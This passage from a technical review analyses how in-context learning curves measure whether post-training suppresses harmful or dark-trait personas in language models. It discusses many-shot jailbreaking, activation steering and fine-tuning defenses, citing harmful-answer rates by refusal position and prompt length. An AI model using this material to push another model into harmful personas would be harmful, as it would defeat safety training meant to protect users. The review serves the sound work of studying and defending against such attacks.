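This is a convenient summary because it is a number of demonstrations that the experimenter can often read straight from the measured curve. But it depends only on α and the ratio of *b* to γ. Suppose 1 − α = 0.5. A checkpoint with *b* = −12 and γ = 1 crosses at 12² = 144 demonstrations, and so does one with *b* = −6 and γ = 0.5. In the second checkpoint, the persona starts out about 400 times as likely, but the demonstrations have half the effect.

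| | *n* = 0 | *n* = 64 | *n* = 144 | *n* = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, *b* = −12, γ = 1 | 0.000006 | 0.018 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| Probability, *b* = −6, γ = 0.5 | 0.0025 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| NLL, *b* = −12, γ = 1 | 12.0 | 4.0 | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| NLL, *b* = −6, γ = 0.5 | 6.0 | 2.1 | 0.69 | 0.13 |

If post-training raised a checkpoint's crossover from 20 to 144 examples, the crossover alone wouldn't show whether post-training had made the persona rarer or the demonstrations weaker. The two explanations are easiest to tell apart at the start of the curve, where their NLLs differ by 6.

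α adds a further difficulty. Between 16 and 144 demonstrations, $n^{0.5}$ rises from 4 to 12, while $0.6\,n^{0.6}$ rises from about 3.2 to 11.8. Over that range the two are similar, yet γ is 1 in the first and 0.6 in the second. A difference in γ between checkpoints therefore means little if α also differs. One solution is to fit both checkpoints with the same α and check how much worse the fit becomes. Another is to report the total gain in log-odds between fixed points, such as zero and 64 demonstrations, which has the same meaning whatever the exponent.

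### Steering as a shift in the prior

Activation steering gives the experimenter a second way to change the odds. Bigelow and colleagues make a steering vector by recording a model's activations for two contrasting sets of answers and subtracting one average from the other. They then add *m* times this vector to the activations in one layer while the model reads the prompt. If the model represents the persona along roughly that direction, steering should add a constant to the log-odds:

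$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b + a\,m + \gamma n^{1-\alpha}$$

The fitted number *a* measures how strongly the vector acts. Since the term *am* doesn't depend on the number of demonstrations, Bigelow and colleagues interpret steering as a change in the prior. The crossover becomes $N^* = (-(am+b)/\gamma)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$. With *b* = −12, γ = 1 and 1 − α = 0.5, steering that adds 3 to the log-odds cuts the crossover from 144 demonstrations to 81, and steering that adds 6 cuts it to 36.

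They measured answers at 33 steering strengths. Positive steering moved the shot curve towards fewer demonstrations and negative steering moved it towards more, as the formula predicts. In Llama-3.1-8B, the effect on the log-odds was approximately linear for strengths between −3 and 3 with the dark traits, and between −1.5 and 1.5 with the nihilist personas. At larger strengths the effect was no longer linear, and the model's answers eventually moved towards 50% even after many demonstrations. Steering usually worked in only one or a few layers, and it had no clear effect in phi-4-mini-instruct.

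These results support adding the two effects together, at least for moderate steering. They give weaker support for calling *b* a "prior", because anything that shifts the log-odds equally at every prompt length would appear in *b*, including a system prompt or a change of speaker labels. Fitted priors, like power-law intercepts, are therefore comparable only between checkpoints given the same prompt format.

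The narcissism persona shows why it is risky to treat *b* and the evidence as separate causes. In Llama-3.1-8B, it had the latest crossover of the five main personas, and moderate steering also affected it less. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that the questionnaire gives the model a weaker signal of that trait. So a poor set of statements could lower both γ and *a* even if the model is not especially resistant to narcissism.

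### When the curve looks like a power law

The Bayesian formulas describe log-odds, while the power law describes the NLL. If *L* is the log-odds of the answer, its NLL is

$$\mathrm{NLL} = \ln(1+e^{-L})$$

The NLL is close to $e^{-L}$ when the answer is very likely (*L* is large) and close to −*L* when the answer is very unlikely (*L* is strongly negative).

Now suppose the log-odds rise in a straight line against the logarithm of *n*, so that $L = b + s\ln n$. Once the answer is likely,

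$$\mathrm{NLL} \approx e^{-b}\,n^{-s}$$

which is a power law with exponent *s*. Before that, the NLL is roughly $-b - s\ln n$, which is a straight line only if the NLL axis is linear. The power law therefore appears after the persona has become likely, and a curve measured before then will give a misleading exponent.

With *b* = −6 and *s* = 2, for example, the crossover comes at about 20 demonstrations. The apparent exponent is much larger after the crossover than before it, although the learning process is the same throughout. It is 0.38 between one demonstration and two, where the NLL falls from 6.0 to 4.6, and 1.97 between 80 and 160, where the NLL falls from 0.061 to 0.016.

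This could produce a false result in a comparison of checkpoints. If a base checkpoint adopts the persona early and its instruction-tuned version adopts it late, most of the base checkpoint's measured curve lies in the steep region and most of the tuned version's lies in the shallow one. A power-law fit would then give the tuned version a smaller exponent even if *s* were identical and only the prior had changed. Plotting the log-odds against ln *n* avoids the problem, because a change in *b* alone leaves the two lines parallel.

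Neither published Bayesian curve has log-odds that are linear in ln *n*. In the formula of Arora and colleagues, the NLL approaches its floor, $-\ln P^+$, exponentially. In the formula of Bigelow and colleagues, the NLL eventually falls as $e^{-\gamma n^{1-\alpha}}$, which is slower than an exponential but faster than any power law. Their derivation is not quite consistent, since they used a power law in the NLL to justify the factor $n^{1-\alpha}$. The formula may still be a good description, because its curve can be close to a power law over the range of an actual experiment.

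### How well the curves fit

Xie and colleagues introduced GINC, a synthetic dataset that allows a test with a known right answer. Its text comes from a set of hidden Markov models, which are small random machines that move between hidden states and emit a symbol at each step. Arora and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on text from five of these machines, with a vocabulary of 50 symbols. They then prompted each model with many short strings from a single machine and measured the probability the model assigned to the correct last symbol of the next string. Models with one or two layers didn't learn from the examples, so the results cover only those with 3 to 16 layers.

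The training text came from the five machines in equal amounts, so the true prior for each was 0.2. The fitted priors were noisy but roughly equal. The fitted efficiency also tended to be higher when the example strings were longer, as expected, since a longer string reveals more about the machine. These checks give some reason to trust the fitted parameters, but they don't show that the method can recover a prior as small as 0.0001, which is the scale that matters for a suppressed persona.

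Arora and colleagues compared the Bayesian curve with the plain power law, the bounded power law and a logistic curve. The table gives typical errors as a percentage of the average probability. To test predictions, they fitted only the first part of each curve and measured the error on the rest. The 10% and 20% columns are averages over the five model depths.

| Curve | GINC, whole curve | From first 5% | From first 10% | From first 20% | Seven real models, whole curve |
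|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 2.7 | 6.2 | 4.2 | 3.4 | 16.8 |
| Bounded power law | 2.7 | 11.4 | 5.7 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Logistic | 2.7 | 8.1 | 6.1 | 3.5 | 16.0 |
| Bayesian | 2.8 | 4.9 | 4.4 | 3.5 | 16.3 |

The Bayesian formula made the best predictions from the first 5% of a curve. With 10%, the plain power law was slightly ahead, and with 20% all four formulas did almost equally well. Arora and colleagues emphasise the 5% result, which may be useful to someone who can use only a few demonstrations, but it gives no reason to prefer the Bayesian formula for a curve already measured over its whole length.

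On the seven real models, the curves' average errors ranged from 16.0% to 16.8% of the average probability. Most differences were not statistically significant, but the logistic curve fit significantly better than the Bayesian one. The high averages come mostly from the test on harmful requests, which accounts for nearly two-thirds of the Bayesian curve's total error. On the three personality questionnaires alone, the average error was 5.0% for the bounded and logistic curves and 5.4% for the Bayesian curve and the plain power law.

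Even there, the ranking of the four curves depended on the model. For Llama 3.1 8B, the Bayesian curve had the largest error on all three questionnaires. For the 405-billion-parameter Llama, the plain power law was worst on all three, perhaps because the large model adopted the traits so fast that most of its curve was flat.

Bigelow and colleagues report much more impressive numbers. Their formula's predictions had the following correlations with data held out from the fit:

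| Model | Answer probabilities | Crossover points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.97 | 0.97 |

On Llama-3.1-70B, the correlation for answer probabilities was again 0.98. All four were instruction-tuned checkpoints.

The held-out data came from steering strengths not used in the fit, at the same numbers of demonstrations. The correlations therefore show that the formula can predict how a new amount of steering will move the curve, but not that the first 20 demonstrations predict what happens at 100. The fits also used averages over many prompts, and Bigelow and colleagues note that their formula describes these averages better than it describes the raw data.

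A high correlation between probabilities is also weak evidence about the prior. The two hypothetical checkpoints that both crossed at 144 demonstrations had priors about 400 times apart, yet their probabilities at *n* = 0, 4, 16, 36, 64, 100, 144, 196 and 256 have a correlation of 0.99. Steering data at many strengths may help to separate them, but an experiment without steering lacks that data. The error measure that Arora and colleagues report has the same weakness because it also uses raw probabilities. For a study of narrowing, it would be better to check the fit on the NLL or log-odds at low *n*, where the prior has the most influence, and to report a joint interval for *b* and γ.

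### Good fits and other mechanisms

Arora and colleagues say their results are compatible with Bayesian learning but don't prove it. The bounded and logistic curves have no terms for characters or weights, yet they did slightly better than the Bayesian curve on the questionnaires.

Zhang and colleagues looked for more direct evidence in the activations of Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that handles text and images. They collected activations under several kinds of prompt and compared fits with one to four clusters, using a score that penalises extra clusters. Two clusters scored best, which is consistent with the model having a safe mode and a harmful mode. But the prompts ranged from safe examples to harmful ones, so the two clusters could also reflect the content of the prompts.

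A rival account treats demonstrations as temporary training. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* that reading a demonstration changes the activations much as a step of fine-tuning on it would. They raised the number of harmful demonstrations from 1 to 16 in two open models, and the activations for a fixed harmful question moved steadily from the region of harmful questions, which the models refuse, towards that of harmless ones. A growing weight on a compliant character could produce the same movement, so the result doesn't favour either account.

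Even if the mechanism isn't Bayesian, the fitted numbers can be useful, because *b* still describes where the curve starts, and γ and α describe how it rises. But a good fit doesn't justify claiming that the model stores a weight for a character and that post-training has changed that weight.

### Whether order matters

The simple Bayesian formulas multiply the odds by one factor per demonstration, so reordering the demonstrations should not change their combined effect. An experiment can test this without fitting a curve.

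Anil and colleagues placed demonstrations of refusal before a prompt with 205 harmful demonstrations, and the rate of harmful answers fell only from 61% to 54%. This result alone is not evidence that order matters, because a few refusals should make little difference against 205 harmful demonstrations.

Chen and colleagues added one refusal to prompts with 32 harmful demonstrations, varied its position, and gave the prompts to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers on two sets of test questions.

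| Position of the refusal | HarmBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5 | 74.8 |
| Start | 58.0 | 69.0 |
| Middle | 42.5 | 51.2 |
| End | 4.2 | 4.5 |

The last row changes more than the order, so it is weaker evidence against the Bayesian formulas than it looks. In that condition the refusal came after the question the model was supposed to answer. The most recent exchange was therefore already a refusal, and the model may have continued from it instead of returning to the earlier question. The paper also gives the 63.5% for 32 demonstrations in one place and for 64 in another.

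The start and middle rows make a fairer comparison because the refusal is the same and precedes the question in both. Moving it from the start to the middle lowered the rate by 15.5 points on one set and 17.8 on the other. This is hard to explain if evidence counts equally in every position, or if the effects of the demonstrations simply add up, as in the simplest version of Chen and colleagues' own theory.

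Zhang and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about position. They spread the same demonstrations over several turns of a conversation and found that the rate of harmful answers still rose with the number of demonstrations. They infer that only the total evidence matters, wherever it is placed. But spreading demonstrations over turns doesn't reorder them, so the experiment doesn't test this claim. Their general formula allows for order effects, because it lets the evidence from each demonstration depend on the ones before it. These effects disappear only when they replace the separate amounts of evidence with an average.

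If recent demonstrations count for more, the shape of the curve changes too. Suppose, in the earlier example with an evidence rate of 0.22, that each demonstration loses 2% of its remaining effect whenever another follows it. The total evidence can then never exceed 0.22/0.02 = 11. A persona with a prior of 0.001 needs 6.9 to reach even odds, which now takes 49 demonstrations instead of 31. A persona with a prior of 0.000001 needs 13.8, so it never reaches even odds. In a model that worked like this, suppression could prevent any number of demonstrations from bringing a persona to even odds, without reducing its prior to zero.

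Random shuffling keeps order effects from favouring particular demonstrations, but it doesn't remove the forgetting of earlier examples. If a checkpoint gives more weight to recent examples, its curve would flatten earlier, which would make the fitted α larger. To test for this, the experimenter can mix eight answers from the opposite character with 56 from the persona, placing the eight at the start, in the middle or just before the final question. If the log-odds vary with position much more in one checkpoint than in the other, a difference in their fitted evidence may come from how they use long prompts. A harmless control task with eight wrong answers in the same positions would show whether the effect is specific to the persona.

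## Comparing base and instruction-tuned checkpoints

Studies disagree about whether post-training changes only the intercept of a shot curve or also its slope. A common view, which comes from Anil and colleagues, is that only the intercept changes, so the persona starts out less likely but demonstrations work as well as before. If that is right, a long enough prompt undoes the narrowing. Arora and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with their Bayesian curve, but Ackerman and Panickssery found that fine-tuning can flatten the slope as well. The three groups trained different models in different ways, which probably accounts for much of the disagreement.

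### Curves followed through training

Anil and colleagues fitted power laws to checkpoints saved during standard alignment training, in which a model learns from conversations between people and an AI assistant. They measured insulting replies at five points between 10% and 100% of supervised fine-tuning, and at five points between 20% and 80% of reinforcement learning. They also measured deceptive answers at 30%, 70% and 100% of reinforcement learning. In all three series, the intercept rose as training went on and the exponent did not fall. (The figure caption describes a decrease in the intercept, but the text and the axes show an increase.) They also saw no significant shift in the floor.

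None of these series includes the model before training, so they would not show early changes, which do sometimes occur. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) fine-tuned models towards one side of a disagreement about values, such as individualism versus collectivism. The models chose the trained side on nearly all new questions within a small fraction of the first pass through the data.

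The size of the rise is also a reason for caution. The scored answers were full-length replies, and the plotted NLLs for insults during reinforcement learning run from about 100 to 160. If the start of a curve rose by 20 only because the persona had become rarer, the persona would have to be about 500 million ($e^{20}$) times less likely than before. Most of such a rise more plausibly comes from the exact wording of the answers, which another model wrote.

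Long answers also make it hard to tell a higher *C* from a higher floor. Suppose that at an early checkpoint the NLL falls from 120 to 100 between 2 and 32 demonstrations, and that later in training the curve starts at 144. If training multiplied the whole curve by 1.2, the later curve reaches 120 at 32 demonstrations. If training added 24 everywhere, it reaches 124. The two differ by about 3% at the end of the measured range, but they have very different consequences:

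| What training did | Demonstrations needed to bring the NLL back to 100 |
|---|---|
| Multiplied the curve by 1.2, no floor | 512 |
| Added a floor of 24 | About 2,100 |
| Raised an existing floor from 90 to 114 | No number is enough |

The finding that the floor didn't move therefore depends on small differences at the right-hand end of the plot. Anil and colleagues say an effective defence would have to reduce the slope or raise the floor, so an undetected rise in the floor would change their conclusion.

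### Whether sharper probabilities explain the rise

Anil and colleagues did test one explanation that has nothing to do with personas. A language model gives each possible next token a score $z_i$ and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

*T* is the temperature, normally 1. Reinforcement learning can lower the effective temperature by spreading the scores further apart, which shifts probability from unlikely tokens to likely ones. If training multiplied every score by 1.5, the NLL of most unusual answers would rise, and running the trained model at *T* = 1.5 would restore the old probabilities exactly.

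Across six temperatures from 0.7 to 1.9, Claude 2.0's intercept on the insulting replies was lowest at 1.3, so the model was somewhat too sharp for these replies. But the improvement was small compared with the intercept's rise during reinforcement learning, so uniform sharpening explains only a small part of that rise. The check doesn't rule out sharpening that affects some tokens or contexts more than others, such as a strong preference for one way of opening a reply.

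Sharpening matters more for one-word questionnaires, because there it can imitate a change in the prior. If a score counts only "Yes" and "No", temperature divides the log-odds by *T*. The Bayesian curve from the previous section becomes

$$\ln\frac{p(n)}{1-p(n)} = \frac{b}{T} + \frac{\gamma}{T}\,n^{1-\alpha}$$

Sharpening corresponds to a *T* below 1, so it multiplies *b* and γ by the same factor and leaves the crossover point unchanged. For example, if a base checkpoint has *b* = −3, γ = 0.5 and 1 − α = 0.5, and post-training doubles all its scores, then *b* becomes −6 and γ becomes 1. Both checkpoints cross over at 36 demonstrations, even though the persona's starting probability falls from 0.047 to 0.0025, which looks like suppression.

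On a power-law plot, the same sharpening makes the curve start higher and fall faster. It could therefore hide a real decrease in slope, making it look as if the exponent did not fall. One remedy is to find the temperature that minimizes each checkpoint's NLL on a control task and use it for that checkpoint's persona curves. Another is to compare crossover points, which don't depend on the temperature.

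### Training on prompts full of demonstrations

Ordinary alignment data contains few prompts with many bad examples, so Anil and colleagues also trained models on such prompts. In the supervised version, the demonstrated questions, the demonstrated answers and the final question could each be harmless or harmful, and the model learned to give a harmless final answer in all eight combinations. Training prompts had 1 to 10 demonstrations and test prompts had 1 to 30. Over as many as 1.07 billion tokens of training, harmful answers became less likely at the start of the curve, but the exponent hardly changed.

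The curves for harmless answers did change shape. With enough training, their slope went to zero, so more demonstrations of harmless answers no longer made such answers more likely. The same models could still learn from examples, as shown by the harmful answers, which became more likely with each added demonstration. If a model already assigns a probability near one to the Assistant persona, thirty more examples of the Assistant can barely raise it, and the remaining NLL comes only from uncertainty about the wording.

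The reinforcement learning experiment used a smaller model from the Claude 2.0 family and replaced the usual harmlessness prompts with many-shot prompts of up to 10 demonstrations. After 200 steps, the intercept for harmful answers was again higher and the exponent was unchanged. Increasing the share of many-shot prompts to as much as half of the training mix made no qualitative difference.

In this version, the NLL of harmless answers rose as well. Training wasn't meant to suppress harmless answers, so a rarer persona can't explain the rise. Anil and colleagues suggest that training had moved the model away from the wording of the answers they scored. The same drift must have affected the harmful answers to some extent, which would have raised their intercept too. A comparison of checkpoints therefore requires a curve for harmless answers of similar length, and only the amount by which the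 intercept for harmful answers rises beyond the intercept for harmless ones can count as suppression.

### When fine-tuning flattened the slope

Ackerman and Panickssery fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 4,000 examples, a mixture of ordinary conversations, number-sequence puzzles and many-shot prompts that ended with a refusal or a polite answer. The many-shot prompts contained insults or harmful answers, and half of them used made-up speaker labels instead of the model's own chat markers. The test sets were new examples of both kinds and two other collections of harmful requests.

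The cleanest comparison uses made-up labels for both the base and the instruction-tuned model. The slope is the change in log NLL each time the number of demonstrations doubles, so a negative slope means that adding demonstrations still lowers the NLL.

| Test set | Slope, original | Slope, fine-tuned | Intercept, original | Intercept, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, same source as training | −0.022 | −0.013 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
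| Harmful requests, second source | −0.003 | 0.003 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Harmful requests, third source | −0.007 | 0.001 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Insults | −0.013 | 0.005 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

The slope moved towards or past zero in every row, and all four changes were statistically significant. The intercept rose on two sets and barely moved on the others. With the model's normal chat markers, fine-tuning again flattened the slope significantly on all four sets, such as from −0.013 to 0.001 for insults. This kind of fine-tuning therefore doesn't change only the intercept, and for insults it would be more accurate to say that it changes only the slope.

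These fits have no floor term. A higher floor could make a curve almost level, but it could not make the NLL rise with more demonstrations. On the second set of harmful requests, the fine-tuned model's NLL did rise with normal markers, with a slope of 0.010 (confidence interval ±0.001), so the model gave the harmful answer less probability after many demonstrations than after a few.

The written answers changed in the same direction. Two other language models judged whether the replies to the longest prompts, which had 48 demonstrations in most sets, were appropriate. For insults with normal markers, the share of appropriate replies rose from 3% or 4% to between 97% and 100%, depending on the judge. For the first set of harmful requests, it rose from about 55% to 98%.

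Ackerman and Panickssery's training worked where Anil and colleagues' had not. Ackerman and Panickssery credit the made-up labels, and say that without them the fine-tuned model didn't generalise beyond its training set. The number of demonstrations is at least as plausible a reason. Their training prompts had 8 to 49 demonstrations of harmful answers, or 8 to 65 insults, and no test prompt had more than 48. Anil and colleagues tested on prompts up to three times as long as the longest training prompt. A model might learn to resist the examples at the prompt lengths it has seen but follow them again in longer prompts. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on at most 33 million tokens (4,000 examples in an 8,192-token window), against 134 million at the first trained checkpoint in the other experiment, so more training doesn't explain their success.

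Nobody has separated the two explanations. Doing so would require training a model with made-up labels on prompts of up to 10 demonstrations, then testing it on prompts with 48. Ackerman and Panickssery concede that the slope might turn downwards in prompts longer than their context window allowed. On the first set of harmful requests, where the slope stayed negative, they extrapolate that the fine-tuned model would start complying at about 256 demonstrations, which would require a window four times as long.

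### The cost to ordinary learning from examples

A model could resist bad demonstrations by ignoring all demonstrations. To check this, Ackerman and Panickssery used a task in which each example pairs a string of 16 ones and zeros with a string of the words "evens" and "odds". The prompt doesn't include the rule, so the model has to infer it from up to 64 examples. The fine-tuned model did about as well as the original. That is good evidence against a general loss of the ability to learn from demonstrations, although the training data included number puzzles meant to protect this sort of ability.

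Other measures showed little or no decline. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality scored out of 10, the average fell from 7.85 to 7.73, well within what chance could produce. The fine-tuned model also refused fewer harmless requests that looked dangerous. After long harmless conversations, however, the judges preferred the original model's replies by more than two to one. The fine-tuned model explained things and made lists less often.

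No experiment tests whether the fine-tuned model would still take up a harmless persona, such as a gloomy poet, from 48 demonstrations. This test would matter most for narrowing, because learning a rule from the parity strings involves no character and the long harmless conversations showed the Assistant in its usual character. If the model wouldn't take up the harmless persona, the training has reduced its range of characters in general; otherwise, the flat slope is specific to bad behaviour.

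The slope can also be flat when the model still has the persona. Fine-tuning included many texts in which an assistant misbehaves for dozens of turns and then recovers. In Bayesian terms, this adds a new character, the assistant who recovers, and the bad demonstrations are as likely under this character as under the malign one. Further demonstrations therefore don't change the odds between the two. The model may represent the malign persona as well as before and still give that persona's answer a low probability at every prompt length.

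### How much training it takes

Arora and colleagues fine-tuned each of their small models of artificial text on only one of the five sources, which had equal true priors. They varied the amount of fine-tuning from 1% to 100% of the data in five passes of pretraining, then refitted the Bayesian curve for all five sources.

Past a certain amount of fine-tuning, almost all of the prior moved abruptly to the favoured source. Larger models needed more fine-tuning before this happened. With more fine-tuning data, the probabilities that the models assigned to the disfavoured sources' own symbols also fell. These probabilities correspond to $P^+$ in the Bayesian curve, so the models had become worse at imitating a disfavoured source even when demonstrations had identified it. Arora and colleagues conclude that small amounts of post-training change the prior and larger amounts also damage the model's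 knowledge.

The amount of fine-tuning in this experiment is hard to compare with that of real models. Arora and colleagues used the same amount of compute to pretrain every model size, so the 3-layer model went through the data 27 times and the 16-layer model 5 times. The largest fine-tuning set was therefore about 19% as large as the 3-layer model's pretraining and as large as all of the 16-layer model's. The larger models changed more slowly even though their fine-tuning was longer relative to their pretraining, which makes the result more striking. The upper end of the experiment has no counterpart in practice, since developers post-train models for less time than they pretrain them.

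With DPO, the damage was broader and came with less data. Each training pair had a favoured continuation from the chosen source and a rejected one from another source, and the amounts ran from 0.1% to 10%. DPO lowered the symbol probabilities for all the sources, including the favoured one. This is a known weakness of the method, which follows from its loss:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y_w)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(y_l)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right]\right)$$

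Here $y_w$ is the favoured text, $y_l$ the rejected one, $p_{\text{ref}}$ the original model, σ the logistic function and β a constant. The loss depends only on the difference between the two terms, so it falls even when the favoured text becomes 10 times less likely and the rejected text 1,000 times less likely.

DPO also changed the shape of the curves, and every formula fitted them worse as training went on. The typical error of the Bayesian curve was 2.8% of the average probability before post-training, 7.0% after supervised fine-tuning and 8.5% after DPO, and the other formulas had similar errors. Suppression inflates these percentages by lowering the average probability, but if no formula describes the curve well, the division into prior and evidence still means less. Many instruction-tuned checkpoints, including Olmo 3 Instruct, have been through DPO, so anyone comparing them should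 report each checkpoint's fitting error alongside the parameters.

### Llama 3.1 8B, base and instruct

Arora and colleagues came closest to a direct test on a released model when they compared Llama 3.1 8B Base with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They fitted the Bayesian curve to both checkpoints on the three dark-triad questionnaires, the harmful-request test and two reasoning benchmarks. The instruction-tuned checkpoint had lower priors for all four unsafe behaviours, but the fitted weight of each behaviour still rose to nearly 1 in both checkpoints as demonstrations were added. Arora and colleagues take this as further evidence that instruction tuning changes only the prior over tasks, not the model's knowledge of them.

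The lower prior is a measurement, subject to the usual caveats about prompt format. The saturation comes mostly from the formula, in which the weight approaches 1 from any starting point above zero, so even a fit to a checkpoint with badly damaged knowledge would saturate. The data can show whether the weight gets close to 1 within the context window, and how probable the answer is when it does.

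If post-training had damaged the model's knowledge of the persona, the instruction-tuned checkpoint would have a lower plateau, $P^+$, than the base checkpoint, even with the persona's weight close to 1. This is a weak test on a yes/no questionnaire, because a model that has learned to give the opposite of the decent answer will also level off near 1.

Arora and colleagues also report that the instruction-tuned checkpoint learned better from demonstrations overall, except on the harmful requests. If that includes the questionnaires, its curves began lower and rose faster, as sharper probabilities would make them do. The base checkpoint's decline near the end of the window may also have made it appear to learn more slowly. Both possibilities are compatible with the lower prior, but each could produce part of it or hide a change in the effect of the demonstrations. Crossover points for the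 two checkpoints on each questionnaire would do much to settle this.

### Newer pairs of checkpoints

No comparison of base and instruction-tuned checkpoints from 2025 or 2026 seems to report a fitted intercept, exponent, prior or evidence rate for a persona. Bigelow and colleagues fitted curves to several newer models, but all were instruction-tuned. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) measures how far a model adopts the personas of 15 historical figures as the prompt includes more facts about them, but it tests only the instruction-tuned Llama 3.3 70B.

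Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) provide the most useful recent data in *Spectrum Tuning*. They compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B on a large collection of tasks in which the right answer depends on who is answering. Many of the prompts contain one person's answers to earlier questions, and the model has to predict that person's next answer, which is close to persona induction with harmless personas. They tried three prompt formats for each instruction-tuned model and kept the best.

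Sorensen and colleagues conclude that post-training preserves a model's ability to use examples to bring out a skill, but harms its ability to override its expectations based on them. In 76 comparisons of accuracy on tasks requiring the second ability, the instruction-tuned version was significantly worse in 35 and better in 7. On eight ordinary benchmarks, in the same format with examples in the prompt, it was better in 8 of 24 comparisons and worse in 2. Safety training alone can't explain the result, because harmless people are as hard to imitate in these tests as anyone else.

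The losses, which are average NLLs, need more care. These are the results for predicting individuals' answers to the World Values Survey, with up to 21 examples:

| Model | Loss, base | Loss, instruct | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.50 | 4.10 | 42.1% | 40.4% |
| Qwen3 14B | 1.74 | 4.35 | 41.1% | 40.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.57 | 1.76 | 41.6% | 39.4% |

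A model that spread its probability evenly over 60 answers would have a loss of about 4.1. The instruction-tuned Gemma had the same loss even though its top answer was right 40% of the time, so it must have been extremely confident when it was wrong. Consistent with this, calibration worsened in both Gemma and Qwen. Most of the increase in loss for these two models therefore looks like sharpening, and a much smaller part looks like a weaker ability to infer a person from examples. Anil and colleagues found little sharpening in Claude 2.0, but that result can't be assumed to hold for newer models.

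Sorensen and colleagues averaged the loss over all numbers of examples that fit into 1,024 tokens. Either a higher starting loss or a slower fall would raise that average, so we can't tell from it which occurred. They suggest that instruction tuning creates very strong priors that are hard to override with examples, which would be an effect on the intercept, but they leave the explanation to future work. They measured the loss after each number of examples, so one could fit the curves without running new prompts.

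The effect isn't inevitable, because post-training can improve a model's ability to take on a person from context if the data reward it. Their own method trained the base models for one pass on a wide range of these tasks, each a description followed by many examples from one source. On new multiple-choice tasks, the resulting models had a lower loss than the base versions in 14 of 15 comparisons.

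The evidence on the separate stages of post-training is only indirect. *AntiPaSTO* (2026) scores how well activation steering controls each released stage of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct. The score was 1.8 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.6 after DPO and 0.3 after reinforcement learning. This fits the finding that DPO disturbs more than supervised fine-tuning. But the base checkpoint scored 0.0, possibly because it couldn't follow the instructions in the test, so these scores can't show what post-training as a whole changed.

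### How far the claim holds

The claim that post-training changes only the intercept is best supported for harmful behaviour, standard alignment training and prompts of a few dozen demonstrations, the conditions Anil and colleagues tested. Even there, post-training may have weakened the demonstrations without changing the exponent, because weakening them all equally changes *C* instead. The claim fails for training that teaches a model to recover from long runs of bad examples, at least up to the lengths used in training. It probably also fails for heavy training of any kind, if the results from Arora and colleagues' small models generalise. Nobody has fitted the curves that would test the claim for harmless personas.

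How much a change in the intercept matters in practice also depends on the length of the context window. If the exponent is 0.1 and post-training doubles *C*, a persona that took 20 demonstrations in the base checkpoint would take about 20,000. At 340 tokens per demonstration, as in the longest harmful prompts, that is 6.8 million tokens, so a change in the intercept alone could put such a persona out of reach in any ordinary use.

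### Whether knowledge of the persona survives

Arora and colleagues' stronger conclusion, that instruction tuning leaves the knowledge untouched, needs a test that doesn't rely on the shot curve. Dierking and colleagues designed such a test, with instructions instead of demonstrations. They used everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers, one for each side of a cultural value. In twelve separate runs, they trained models towards each side of six values. At each checkpoint they asked the model to give the answer that followed a described principle, and also asked it which of the two answers expressed that principle. A model that recognises the answer but doesn't give it has kept the knowledge, while one that fails at both may have lost it.

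As training went on, the models followed the opposing principle less often. In most of these failures they also failed to recognise the right answer, and in only a small share did they simply refuse to comply. Dierking and colleagues saw steerability decline with supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning from human preferences, even in areas of life that the training questions never covered. The models' default answers shifted almost at once, while steerability declined gradually. In Arora and colleagues' small models, too, the prior moved first and the knowledge degraded later.

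So models cannot always draw on a disfavoured point of view when asked, although they may still retain some knowledge of it. A little further fine-tuning on recognition questions alone restored much of the lost steerability and left most of the new default in place. This suggests that the models had lost access to the knowledge rather than the knowledge itself, but the recognition questions contain the correct pairings, so the models could have relearned some of it. Some checkpoints that no longer picked the opposing answer from a list could also still argue for it in their own words, although this ability declined later too.

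Training on a single value with fixed answers is much more one-sided than the post-training of a released assistant, and Dierking and colleagues say that their set-up isn't meant to describe deployed models. Their recognition question is still easy to reuse. Before running any demonstrations, an experimenter can describe the persona to the instruction-tuned checkpoint and ask which answer to each questionnaire item fits that persona. The base checkpoint can get the same question, with a few worked examples about other personas to show the task. If both checkpoints score equally well and the instruction-tuned one still needs ten times as many demonstrations, it has kept its knowledge of the persona and something else has changed. If the instruction-tuned checkpoint scores worse, a lower prior can't fully explain why it needs more demonstrations.

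## Comparing reasoning checkpoints

A reasoning checkpoint has different weights from its predecessor and writes a chain of reasoning before it answers. Either difference could change how readily the model adopts a persona. The chain also complicates the measurement, because the probability of "Yes" depends on what the model happened to write first.

### Scoring an answer that follows a chain

Let *x* be the whole prompt, including the demonstrations and the new question, and let *z* be a chain. The probability of a fixed answer $a^*$ is an average over all the chains the model might write:

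$$P(a^* \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim P(z \mid x)}\left[P(a^* \mid x, z)\right]$$

Nobody can list every chain, so the experimenter samples *N* of them, appends the fixed answer to each and reads off its probability. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, score reference answers this way, averaging the probabilities before taking the logarithm:

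$$\mathrm{NLL} \approx -\ln\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} P(a^* \mid x, z_i)\right)$$

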